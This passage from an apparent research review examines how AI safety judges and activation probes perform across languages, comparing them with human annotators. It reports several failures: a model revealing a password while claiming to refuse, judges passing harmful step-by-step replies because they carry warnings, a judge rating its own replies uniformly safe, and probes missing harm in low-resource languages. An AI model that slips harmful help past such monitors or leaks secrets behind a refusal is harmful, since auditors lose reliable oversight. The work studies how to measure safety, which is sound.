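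Verdicts in European languages matched the English ones best. On reading comprehension, kappa between English and Spanish or German verdicts ranged from 0.30 to 0.61. On mathematics, Llama 3.3's English and Telugu verdicts agreed no more than expected by chance (kappa 0.002).

Larger judges were not reliably more consistent. Fu and Liu found no steady trend across versions of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the 14-billion version was more consistent than the largest on translation. Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use, averaged 0.27 for consistency on yes/no verdicts, the same as Qwen 2.5 and lower than GPT-4o's 0.34. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multilingual training, because Aya has less than half as many parameters as Qwen and may be weaker at mathematics. All five judges are also now old models.

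### Six judges of the same safety questions

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, ran a similar test on safety. GPT-4o-mini answered 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated fields, such as credit scoring and hiring, and 56 requests about violence, crime and other overt harms. The team translated each request and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu with Google Translate. Six judges then answered yes or no to whether each reply refused, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and showed cultural sensitivity.

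For the safety question, the table shows how often each judge's verdicts matched across the six languages, with Krippendorff's alpha:

| Judge | Regulated advice: match | Regulated advice: alpha | Overt harm: match | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.3% | 0.46 | 94.7% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | undefined | 84.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.0% | 0.58 | 93.8% | 0.76 |
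| Command-A | 98.7% | 0.09 | 94.6% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.3 | 98.1% | 0.51 | 97.4% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 98.8% | 0.29 | 95.5% | 0.75 |

Command-A has both a 98.7% match and a near-zero alpha on regulated advice because one label dominates, which also explains the dog examiners' low kappa. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Command-A's observed disagreement was 1.3%, so an alpha of 0.09 implies an expected disagreement of about 1.5%. Chance would produce that figure if Command-A had used the rarer label, "unsafe", for only about 13 of its 1,800 verdicts.

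Command-A therefore did not change its verdict often. But when it labelled a reply unsafe in one language, it had only about a 10% chance of doing so in any given other language. An auditor is useful because of those few flags, so the low alpha is a warning, although 13 verdicts are too few for a firm conclusion about the judge.

GPT-4o-mini graded its own replies about regulated advice and labelled every one safe in all six languages. Haiku labelled most of the same replies unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. The two judges can't both be accurate, and GPT-4o-mini may be the less accurate one despite its perfect consistency. Vishnubhotla and colleagues collected no human labels, so their results can't show which judge was right.

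The disagreement between judges is just as bad in English. On the safety of regulated advice, alpha between the six judges was between −0.04 and −0.01 in every language. The judges seem to apply different definitions of "safe", and no improvement in their Telugu would fix that. They agreed much better on whether a reply to an overtly harmful request was a refusal, with an alpha of about 0.9 in every language. On whether such a reply was safe, alpha fell from 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu. (The French and Farsi results for regulated advice are identical to the last decimal on all six questions, so one set is probably a copying error.)

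Changing the wording affected verdicts about as much as changing the language. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each English reply about regulated advice in ten ways, for example more formally or with the conclusion first. Gemini's safety verdicts matched in 77.9% of comparisons between these rewrites, compared with 87.3% across languages. Haiku was slightly more consistent across rewrites than across translations, and the other four judges hardly differed between the two. Some rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, so a changed verdict was not always an error. Still, some of the apparent inconsistency between languages may be a general sensitivity to phrasing.

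### Ten languages checked by people

The joint exercise that Vij and colleagues describe includes the human labels that these consistency studies lack. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the tests. The full set had 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which here meant using hidden or conflicting instructions to try to make the model break its rules. Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model from a different family then judged whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The institutes chose this judge for its balance of cost and performance after small-scale checks. Annotators from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea labelled the replies in the nine non-English languages.

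| Language | Judge's and annotators' labels differ | Replies written in English instead |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | 62% on the main prompt set |
| Telugu | 15.0% | over 75% for one model |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | occasional |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 35% for one model |
| French | 8.3% | none reported |
| Korean | 6.7% | none reported |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | 50% for one model, 3% for the other |
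| Swahili, Malay | 5% or less | some |
| English | 5% or less | not applicable |

Resource tier does not predict this order. The judge agreed with the annotators more often in Swahili than in Japanese, Mandarin or French.

The rates are also a poor measure of how well the judge reads each language, because so many replies were in English. One Telugu prompt asked how to run a deepfake advertising campaign using a brand's spokesperson without permission. Both models answered in English, and one gave step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics. The judge accepted this reply because of the ethics section. The exercise counts this misgraded English reply under Telugu.

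Some disagreements were about whether a reply was a refusal rather than whether it was harmful. In French, the judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases but disagreed in 8% about whether the reply was a refusal, so disputes about refusals seem to account for most of the overall 8.3% disagreement rate. The institutes also left jailbreaking prompts out of the Cantonese and Farsi sets, although these prompts produced the most disagreements in every non-English language where they used them. The Farsi rate would probably have been higher with them.

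The human labels also have weaknesses. The Farsi and Telugu labels each came from one person. In Korean, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts, and the sample annotation sheet, in Swahili, also shows them. The Korean team reported that the judge's output sometimes led a reviewer to reconsider. Such influence would pull the human labels towards the judge's and make the judge look more accurate than it was. The results also come from a single run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave similar results.

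The judge's most common error was accepting harmful help that follows a warning. In one case, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The reply explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply as factual and suitably cautious, but the annotator rejected it because its tone and detail encouraged the act. The judge also made this error in English, mostly on questions about privacy, so translation is not the main cause.

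The annotators also differed in how they treated warnings. The Cantonese annotator followed the guidelines strictly and accepted a reply that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a disclaimer, but found this rule questionable. Such leniency would bring the human labels closer to the judge's and may partly explain the low rate in Cantonese.

Other errors were more obvious. A French prompt told the model not to reveal the password "Delta012" and then asked for it. The model replied that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge cited the refusal as proof that the model had kept the secret. In Farsi, the judge missed refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, and some other disputes concerned local law or indirect ways of refusing. In Malay, the judge looked for an exact forbidden term and passed a reply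 that discussed the same idea in other words.

### Half the harmful replies missed

For Japanese, Japan's institute published full counts on the 400 prompts of the main set, which cover everything except jailbreaking and some of the privacy questions. For both models together, they are:

| | Annotators: acceptable | Annotators: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 689 | 59 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 0 | 52 |

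The judge raised no false alarms but missed 59 of the 111 unacceptable replies, or 53%. It also missed 159 of the 376 replies that annotators classed as refusals. It labelled 10% of one model's replies and 3% of the other's as unacceptable, while the annotators labelled 20% and 7.5%. It ranked the models correctly but understated both failure rates by half or more.

The institute considers the judge promising as a screening tool because it never flagged an acceptable reply. That is useful if reviewers have little time and check only the replies it flags. But an audit usually screens replies to find the harmful ones, and this judge would have missed more than half of them.

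The overall agreement figures do not show this. The judge and the annotators agreed on acceptability for 93% of the replies, and Cohen's kappa is 0.60. Researchers often consider a kappa of that size enough to validate a judge.

### Human checks in other studies

Three other multilingual studies that rely on a judge also compared it with people:

| Study | Judge | Replies with human labels | Who read them | Agreement |
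|---|---|---|---|---|
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | 3,000 in 12 languages | 18 bilingual employees, allowed to use Google Translate | kappa 0.64 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 | 3,520 per audited model in 8 languages | authors who are native speakers | 90% accuracy |
| *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* | GPT-5.2 | 300 in 10 languages | two authors; outside native speakers for Chinese, Thai and Bengali; Google Translate for the rest | kappa 0.80 to 0.83 |

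The judge's kappa of 0.64 in *IndicSafe* is close to the agreement among annotators, 0.67, and could hardly have been much higher against labels this uncertain. Kappa ranges from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi, but with about 250 replies per language, chance alone would produce a spread about that wide. However, Hindi and Bengali score highest and Punjabi and Nepali lowest, which is roughly the order expected from the amount of text available in each language. In a separate review of 400 cases, the judge labelled 33 unsafe replies safe and 15 harmless ones unsafe, so it leaned towards leniency, as the judge in the joint exercise did.

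The judge in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) had the easier task of deciding only whether a model had written a requested article based on a false claim or had refused. Two people gave the same label 97% of the time on a trial sample of 100. GPT-4o matched the human labels on 90.1% of replies and Llama 3.3 on 89.9%. Both models were less accurate and more variable in Igbo.

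An accuracy of 90% is weak evidence that a judge works when nearly all the replies have the same label, as the always-safe judge showed. According to the human labels, Llama 3.3 wrote the false article in Nepali more than 97% of the time for every region. Khan and colleagues don't report how many refusals the judges caught in each language.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* has the highest agreement and the newest judge, but its sample of 300 replies, 30 per language, is the smallest. If the judge and a rater disagreed on two of a language's 30 replies, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from about 1% to 22%. The audited models gave unsafe replies in only 2% to 28% of cases overall, so unless the authors deliberately picked more unsafe replies, the sample has too few in each language to estimate how many the judge misses.

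In six of the nine non-English languages, including Swahili and Javanese, people judged the replies through Google Translate. Their agreement with GPT-5.2 in those languages shows that the machine translation and the original led to similar verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that a Swahili speaker would have agreed with either verdict. Kappa averaged 0.96 in English, which suggests that agreement was lower in the other languages.

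In the same study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded another 9,450 replies, and their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.75. This makes it less likely that the results depend on a quirk of one judge. All three could still share errors, such as accepting replies that give a warning and then provide harmful help.

### Whether judge error could create a language effect

*IndicSafe* reports that a model's replies to the same prompt in twelve languages all received the same label only 12.8% of the time. It treats this as a failure of the models, but the judge may be partly responsible. Given the mix of labels in that study, a kappa of 0.64 implies that the judge matched human raters on about 76% of replies. If a model behaved identically in all twelve languages and the judge's errors were random, the chance of all twelve labels being correct would be 0.76¹², or about 4%.

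The calculation shows that an imperfect judge could produce very low agreement on its own, although real errors cluster on ambiguous prompts instead of occurring at random, and some of the mismatches are the human raters' mistakes. The labels also overlap, because the judge's instructions count an appropriate refusal as "safe" but offer "refusal" as a separate label. In the study's published examples, a reply that discouraged arson is labelled safe, while one that declined to teach shoplifting is labelled a refusal. If a model refused the same request in twelve languages, the judge could split those refusals between the two labels, and the study would count the split as inconsistency.

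A judge that is more lenient in other languages can also make English look more dangerous. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that 22 of 61 model configurations gave unsafe replies most often in English, contrary to the usual finding. The effect was strongest in xAI's Grok models, whose eight non-reasoning configurations had 35.4% of English replies and 18.8% of Bengali replies judged unsafe. If the models behaved identically in both languages, a judge that caught every unsafe English reply but missed nearly half of the unsafe Bengali ones would produce the same result. Such a miss rate is plausible, since the judge in the joint exercise missed 53% of unsafe replies in Japanese.

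The study has better evidence against this explanation than its small validation sample. The researchers read 300 prompt and reply pairs from the configurations that did worst in English, and found that the English replies complied in detail while those in low-resource languages refused briefly. They also used a cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check whether Grok's safe replies in other languages came from failing to understand the prompt. It classed 2.2% as failures to understand, and correcting for these changed the rate of unsafe replies by less than one percentage point. GPT-4.1-mini may have the same weaknesses as the original judge, so the reading of the 300 pairs is stronger evidence.

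Khan and colleagues avoid the problem in their first experiment by having native speakers label every reply, so a judge model can't have caused the differences they found between languages. When asked for false stories about Nigeria, Llama 3.3 complied with 69% of requests in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali.

In their second experiment, Llama 3.3 wrote and then judged nearly 670,000 replies covering 195 countries. Nepali compliance ranges from 73% to 87% depending on the country, although people had found over 97% for every region in the first experiment. The team had changed the prompts to use names of people and places from each country, which may have led to more refusals. The judge may also have mistaken some Nepali articles for refusals. The published figures don't separate the two explanations, so the second experiment is a weak basis for comparing languages. Its main finding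 is that, in English, Llama 3.3 was more willing to write false stories about countries with lower scores on the United Nations' Human Development Index. This finding is more reliable because it compares countries within one language, so a judge's poor Igbo cannot affect it.

Human labels in the joint exercise also showed real differences between languages. When annotators accepted a model's reply in one language and rejected its reply in another, the content of the two replies differed in over 80% of cases. In the remaining cases, annotators applied different standards to similar replies.

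### Translating replies before judging them

One way to avoid a judge's weakness in a language is to translate every reply into English first. The judge then works in its strongest language and applies one standard to all replies, but its verdict also depends on the translator.

Some translation errors remove the harm. In the joint exercise, a prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, and the Malay version used a neutral verb meaning "copy". That error was in a prompt translated from English, but the same substitution in a reply translated into English would hide the harm from the judge. Other translations make nonsense look meaningful. One model, asked in Telugu whether a named man was a certain person's father, produced text so garbled that the annotators could only estimate a translation. Their English version reads as a mostly coherent biography of a film star. A judge given that version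 would grade a plausible invention about a real-sounding person instead of the gibberish a Telugu reader would see.

Even when the translation is adequate, the English verdict can be the worse one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts on English replies and their Hindi translations. One reply lacked the warnings that its subject called for, and Gemini labelled the Hindi version unsafe for that reason but the English original safe. Translating the Hindi into English before judging might have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one.

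Translation therefore makes verdicts more comparable, but not necessarily more accurate. Testing properly whether it improves accuracy requires three verdicts on the same replies: the judge's on the original, the judge's on the translation, and a native speaker's on the original. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* comes close to this test, but it gives the judge the original and, in most languages, gives the human the translation.

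### Remedies that improve consistency

Fu and Liu propose a majority vote of three open models, Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and Aya Expanse. On yes/no verdicts about reading comprehension, the vote had a kappa of 0.32 across languages, compared with 0.07 for Llama 3.3, the worst of the three. They compare the vote with the worst judge because a user may not know in advance which judge is unreliable.

The vote looks less useful when compared with the best of the three models. Qwen 2.5 alone reached 0.36 on that task, and across the five tasks and two kinds of verdict, the best single model beat the vote in eight of ten cases. A user with a small test set in the relevant languages could therefore often do better by choosing one judge. Fu and Liu report only the vote's consistency, so its accuracy is unknown. On safety questions, a vote would also combine judges that use different definitions of safety.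 If a panel included GPT-4o-mini, which labelled all the regulated advice safe, and Haiku, which labelled most of it unsafe, its verdicts would depend mainly on the third judge.

Asking the judge to explain its verdict made it slightly more consistent. Fu and Liu tested GPT-4o with two rubrics on two tasks, and kappa rose in all four comparisons, by 0.005 to 0.07. With the largest gain, on reading comprehension, the average grade fell from 4.66 to 4.57. Every answer deserved a 5, so the judge had become slightly less accurate. Giving it a more detailed rubric didn't reliably improve consistency.

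Vij and colleagues recommend trying different judges, wordings and prompt languages on each dataset, and having the judge send borderline cases to people. Sending cases to people would help only with replies that the judge marks as borderline. In the DNA example, the judge treated the warning as a reason to accept the reply, so it might never have passed the case on. Having people who know the language read a random sample of the accepted replies would catch such errors. In the Japanese data, about one accepted reply in thirteen was unacceptable, so a sample of 100 would have contained about eight unacceptable replies.

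## Probes for harmful requests: lost separation or a shifted threshold

Two 2026 papers disagree about why probes for harmful requests do worse in low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues find that the main cause is a downward shift in scores, which a new threshold can largely fix. Balani and Panda find that the probes lose separation between harmful and harmless prompts when the harmless ones sound harmful, and that changing the threshold can't restore it.

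### How the probes score a prompt

Both teams read the activations, h(x), at the last token of the prompt. With μ_H and μ_N for their averages over harmful and harmless prompts, the direction v that Aziz and colleagues use and a prompt's score s(x) are:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

s(x) = h(x) · v

The researchers compute the direction v from prompts in ten high-resource languages, including English. They use activations from layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the layers where removing v reduces refusals most.

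Balani and Panda instead fit a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability of harm:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h(x) + b))

The fitting procedure rescales each activation to a common range, then chooses the weights w and the offset b to match the labels on 450 English prompts. Each prompt supplies 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-7B and 4,096 in Aya Expanse 8B, so a probe has enough weights to fit almost any labelling of 450 examples. The probe uses the layer with the best AUROC in English.

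An AUROC is easier to judge as an error rate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a standard conversion. If harmful and harmless scores each follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold halfway between the averages then misclassifies a share Φ(−d/2) of each group:

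| AUROC | Distance between averages | Errors in each group at the halfway threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 23% |
| 0.79 | 1.1 | 28% |
| 0.56 | 0.2 | 46% |

### The case for a shifted threshold

The argument of Aziz and colleagues has five steps:

1. Models refuse fewer harmful prompts in low-resource languages. Averaged over three models, refusal falls from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 78.9% in seven mid-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).
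2. The models still answer most harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, refusing only 9.8% of them. The gap is therefore specific to harmful requests.
3. The direction learned from high-resource languages still separates harmful from harmless prompts. Most of the 23 languages have an AUROC above 0.85, and the weakest are still well above chance.
4. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower along this direction, so fewer of them reach the range in which the model usually refuses.
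5. A few labelled examples in the target language are enough to set a better threshold. One or two harmful and one or two harmless prompts often raise F1, and at such small numbers this usually works better than computing a new direction from the same examples.

They conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. Adding or removing the direction also changes how often the models refuse, which suggests that the models use this information.

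Some languages differ from the averages in the second step. In Amharic, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% and 39.8%. Its refusals in those two languages therefore had little to do with whether a prompt was harmful. GPT-4o-mini labelled the refusals. Its labels matched people's on 92.5% of 600 replies, and it tended to count too many replies as refusals. The AUROCs don't depend on its labels, because they use the dataset's own labels for the prompts.

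An AUROC of 0.85 is also fairly weak. By the conversion above, even the best threshold would misclassify about 23% of prompts, so some languages may have lost separation as well as calibration. The downward shift also suggests lost separation, because Aziz and colleagues describe it mainly for harmful prompts. If harmless scores stay where they are, the two groups move closer together, whereas moving the threshold would fully correct an equal fall in both.

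How much a new threshold helps also depends on the model. The team trained a related classifier on ten directions instead of one, added examples from one low-resource language and tested it on the others. For Gemma, average F1 was about the same whether the added examples came from the test language (0.912) or another (0.908). For Llama, it fell from 0.804 to 0.628 when the examples came from another language. An auditor might therefore get by with labelled examples in one low-resource language for Gemma, but would need them in each language for Llama.

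### Why the choice of harmless prompts matters

All of these results use harmless prompts that are easy to tell from harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues extended PolyRefuse, a dataset introduced in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its harmful prompts come mainly from collections of blunt instructions such as AdvBench, where a typical prompt is a request for a defamatory article about a president. The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests, such as for tips on staying healthy. A probe could separate the two sets by topic or style without detecting whether a request would cause harm.

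A probe for harmful requests can rely on a cue as trivial as a full stop. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that AdvBench prompts end with one and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so punctuation alone separates the two datasets almost perfectly. He removed this punctuation before fitting his probes. Translation would often preserve such a cue, so a probe relying on it would appear to transfer to other languages.

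Balani and Panda checked prompt length, another cue of this kind. Ranking prompts by length alone gave an AUROC of 0.688 for AdvBench against Alpaca, but only 0.534 for their hard set. They don't mention removing punctuation, so full stops may have contributed to their results on easy negatives.

### Harmless prompts that sound harmful

Their hard set is XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test of when models refuse harmless questions. It contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also contains 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, for example by replacing the Python process with a person.

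Balani and Panda wrongly call their 200 harmful prompts "safe requests deliberately written to resemble unsafe ones", which describes the harmless half. This is probably a mistake in the wording and not in the labels, because their counts of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts match the original. If they had used safe prompts in both halves, there would be no harm to detect and the experiment would be meaningless.

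They translated both the easy and the hard set into nine languages with a small version of the *No Language Left Behind* model, and scored the translations with probes trained only on English. The table gives AUROCs, along with a measure of translation quality called chrF:

| Language (their tier) | chrF | Qwen, easy | Qwen, hard | Aya, easy | Aya, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
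| French (high) | 72.8 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Spanish (high) | 76.6 | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| Mandarin (high) | 62.4 | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Vietnamese (mid) | 67.6 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic (mid) | 67.7 | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi (mid) | 72.0 | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu (low) | 68.6 | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
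| Swahili (low) | 61.9 | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic (low) | 55.5 | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

With easy negatives, the Qwen probe transfers almost perfectly to all nine languages. With hard negatives, it still does well in French, but its score drops to 0.79 in Telugu and Swahili and to 0.56 in Amharic, where the 95% confidence interval (0.496 to 0.601) includes chance. By the conversion above, no threshold would get the error rate much below 28% in Telugu or Swahili, or 46% in Amharic. The two models were built by different companies, and their results are very similar.

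### Translation quality and tokenisation

Bad translations could produce the same pattern without any fault in the probe. To check this, Balani and Panda translated the hard prompts back into English with the same model and compared them with the originals using chrF, which scores from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences two texts share. Languages with lower chrF scores had larger drops in Qwen (r = −0.75), but without Amharic the correlation was −0.46 and no longer statistically significant.

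Languages with similar chrF can differ widely in how much AUROC drops. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese all have a chrF of about 68, but the AUROC in Qwen drops by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Swahili and Mandarin both have a chrF of about 62, but the drops are 0.204 and 0.035. Translation quality as chrF measures it can't account for these differences.

However, chrF can miss the errors that matter most here. Fifty of XSTest's safe prompts depend on double meanings or figures of speech, such as "killing time". A word-for-word translation may be meaningless or violent in the target language and still translate back into the original English. The prompt's "safe" label would then no longer fit the text the model reads.

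They also correlated resource tier with the size of the drop while holding chrF constant. The partial correlations were 0.695 for Qwen and 0.709 for Aya, with published p-values of 0.038 and 0.032. Those p-values match a calculation that doesn't subtract a degree of freedom for chrF. Subtracting it gives about 0.056 and 0.049, so the evidence for a separate effect of tier is borderline.

Another possible cause is tokenisation. A model usually splits words into more tokens in languages that were rare in its training data. Balani and Panda define fertility as the average number of tokens per word of the English original. For Qwen it ranges from 1.07 in Mandarin to 8.19 in Telugu. When a sentence is split into many tokens, less information about harm may reach the last one, where the probe reads.

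Higher fertility went with larger drops (r = 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya). With chrF and fertility held constant, the correlation between tier and drop fell to 0.28 and 0.42, and neither was significant. But fertility was not significant either with chrF and tier held constant. There were only nine languages, and the low-resource ones tended to have high fertility, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

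The Hindi results suggest that fertility (tokens per word) doesn't fully explain the drop in AUROC. Qwen splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic (5.34 and 5.16 tokens per word), but the AUROC drops by 0.069 in Hindi and 0.416 in Amharic. This comparison works only for Qwen. Aya uses 3.93 tokens per word in Hindi and 8.06 in Amharic, so fertility could explain its smaller drop in Hindi.

### Other reasons the separation could fall

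The easy and hard conditions differ in their harmful prompts as well as their harmless ones. The harmful prompts are blunt instructions from AdvBench in the easy condition and one-sentence questions from XSTest in the hard one. XSTest's harmful prompts may be harder to recognise as harmful in Amharic, whatever they are compared with. Pairing AdvBench's harmful prompts with XSTest's safe ones would help to separate the effect of changing the harmful prompts from the effect of changing the harmless ones.

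The best English layer also changed, from 13 with easy negatives to 23 with hard negatives in Qwen, and from 3 to 20 in Aya. Later layers may be worse places to look for something that languages share. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, trained a classifier to identify a prompt's language from the activations of Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. Its accuracy was 99.6% near the first layer, 40% in the middle and 96% at the last, so the middle layers carry the least information about the prompt's language.

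The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop on Amharic. A middle layer might have transferred better for Qwen, whose layer 23 of 28 is well past the middle, but Aya's layer 20 of 32 is closer to the middle and shows nearly the same drop.

A more serious problem is that Balani and Panda train the probe on all 450 English prompts and then test it on translations of the same 450. If a model represents a French translation and its English original similarly, the probe can label the translation correctly because it resembles a training prompt, even if it would fail on a new French request. The French AUROC of 0.993 may therefore overstate how well the probe detects harm in that language.

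Even the English score may be too high. It comes from cross-validation, which scores the probe on prompts left out of its training. But XSTest has groups of similar prompts, so a held-out prompt is likely to resemble some of the training prompts. Tsatsos avoided this by holding out a whole type of safe prompt together with its unsafe counterparts. His AUROCs on XSTest were 0.88 to 0.93 for four base models, compared with 0.997 and 0.998 for Balani and Panda. The models and the way of reading the activations also differed, so the similarity between training and test prompts may explain only part of the gap.

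The drop in low-resource languages is still real, but part of it may reflect how closely the model's representation of a translated sentence matches that of the original, rather than how well the model represents harm.

Finally, an English probe can fail in Amharic even if the model represents harm well there. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation itself gets worse, but they never trained a probe on Amharic prompts to see whether it would do better. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) shows a similar failure within English. Schwarz trained probes to distinguish AdvBench's harmful requests from Alpaca's harmless ones, then tested them on 70 matched pairs, each with one harmful and one harmless request on the same topic. The AUROC fell from at least 0.996 on an ordinary test to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the matched pairs. New probes trained on matched pairs recovered the distinction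 in all three models he tried, so the activations contained information that the original probes did not use.

### Whether harm has the same direction in every language

Other studies compare the directions themselves and leave verdicts aside. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then wrote a second version of each question adapted to local culture and usage. For each language the team took the difference between the average activations of harmful and safe prompts, r_lang, and calculated how much of the English difference, r_en, it retained:

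retained share = (r_en · r_lang) / (r_en · r_en)

A share of 100% would mean that harmful and safe prompts are as far apart along the English direction as they are in English. At layer 16, the share was below 10% in 11 of 12 combinations of language and model, and the exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For the literal translations, the share was slightly negative in six of the 12 combinations, so harmful prompts scored a little lower than safe ones on average.

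Adapting prompts to the local culture mattered far less than changing their language. The directions for literal and adapted prompts were almost identical, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. A probe that fails on the adapted version of a Hausa prompt would probably fail on the literal version too.

These results are hard to reconcile with the others. Aziz and colleagues also tested Amharic and Swahili, on models from the same Llama and Qwen families, and found separation well above chance. A small retained share doesn't rule out good separation, since two groups can be close together without overlapping if each is tightly packed. But a negative share means that the groups are, on average, in the wrong order. The prompts are a likely reason for the conflict. The measure compares harmful prompts with safe ones, so if the safe prompts differ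 in topic or style between English and Hausa, it no longer captures the same contrast in both languages. Oppong and colleagues add that the splitting of Amharic words into many tokens probably distorts their measurements.

In the same study, the English-trained probes often gave harmful prompts in Hausa and Twi a low probability of being unsafe. A shifted threshold could explain these low probabilities as easily as lost separation could. Mistral's probe, by contrast, gave harmful Swahili prompts fairly high probabilities, even though the Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one.

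Kompella and Mahajan found that harm directions were much better aligned across languages in Sarvam-30B. They paired each harmful prompt with a matched harmless one and translated both into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. In the middle of the network, the harm directions in these languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with English. The vector separating harmful from harmless prompts was longer in English (37.4) than in the other languages (22 to 25), so the retained share is roughly 53% to 60%. Sarvam-30B was built for the tested languages, unlike the Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models behind the African-language figures, and its training may explain why it retains so much more.

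A related dispute concerns the refusal direction, which researchers compute in much the same way but select for its effect on whether a model refuses. Wang and colleagues compared 14 languages, found their refusal directions nearly parallel, and called the direction universal across languages in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests. Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language they tested, and models often complied with harmful requests in it.

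*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) compared the refusal directions for Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with the English one in Qwen2.5-14B. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions were not, and she concludes that universality is a matter of degree. At layer 30, the layer chosen for English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one. The match with English was best at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and at layers 20 to 25 for Tajik. An auditor who reads every language at the best English layer could therefore miss a signal that is present at another layer. Her results come from one model, and she checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, so errors in the Bashkir prompts are a particular risk.

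Parallel directions don't guarantee good separation. Both studies also report silhouette scores, which measure how much closer each prompt's activations lie to their own group (harmful or harmless) than to the other. The maximum is 1. In Llama, Wang and colleagues found 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.23 for Chinese. In Qwen2.5-14B, Ivanova found 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and about 0.05 for Bashkir. Both used Alpaca for the harmless prompts, which are easy to distinguish from harmful ones, yet the groups were still less distinct outside English. The score is a rough guide, however, because in Llama it was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German, even though the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

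The angle between two directions is also weak evidence about how well they detect harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer fitted one direction to the last token's activations and another to the maximum of each activation across the prompt's tokens. In English, on the same models, the two directions were 73° apart, but each gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 when he applied it to the other kind of activation data. Measuring a probe's AUROC in each language is better than inferring it from geometry.

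### The same problems in English

Probes can have a misplaced threshold or trouble with hard negatives even when the language stays the same. Tsatsos trained four probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, another English set. At the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, because those prompts received lower scores. An auditor who saw the same drop after switching from English to Swahili might easily blame the language.

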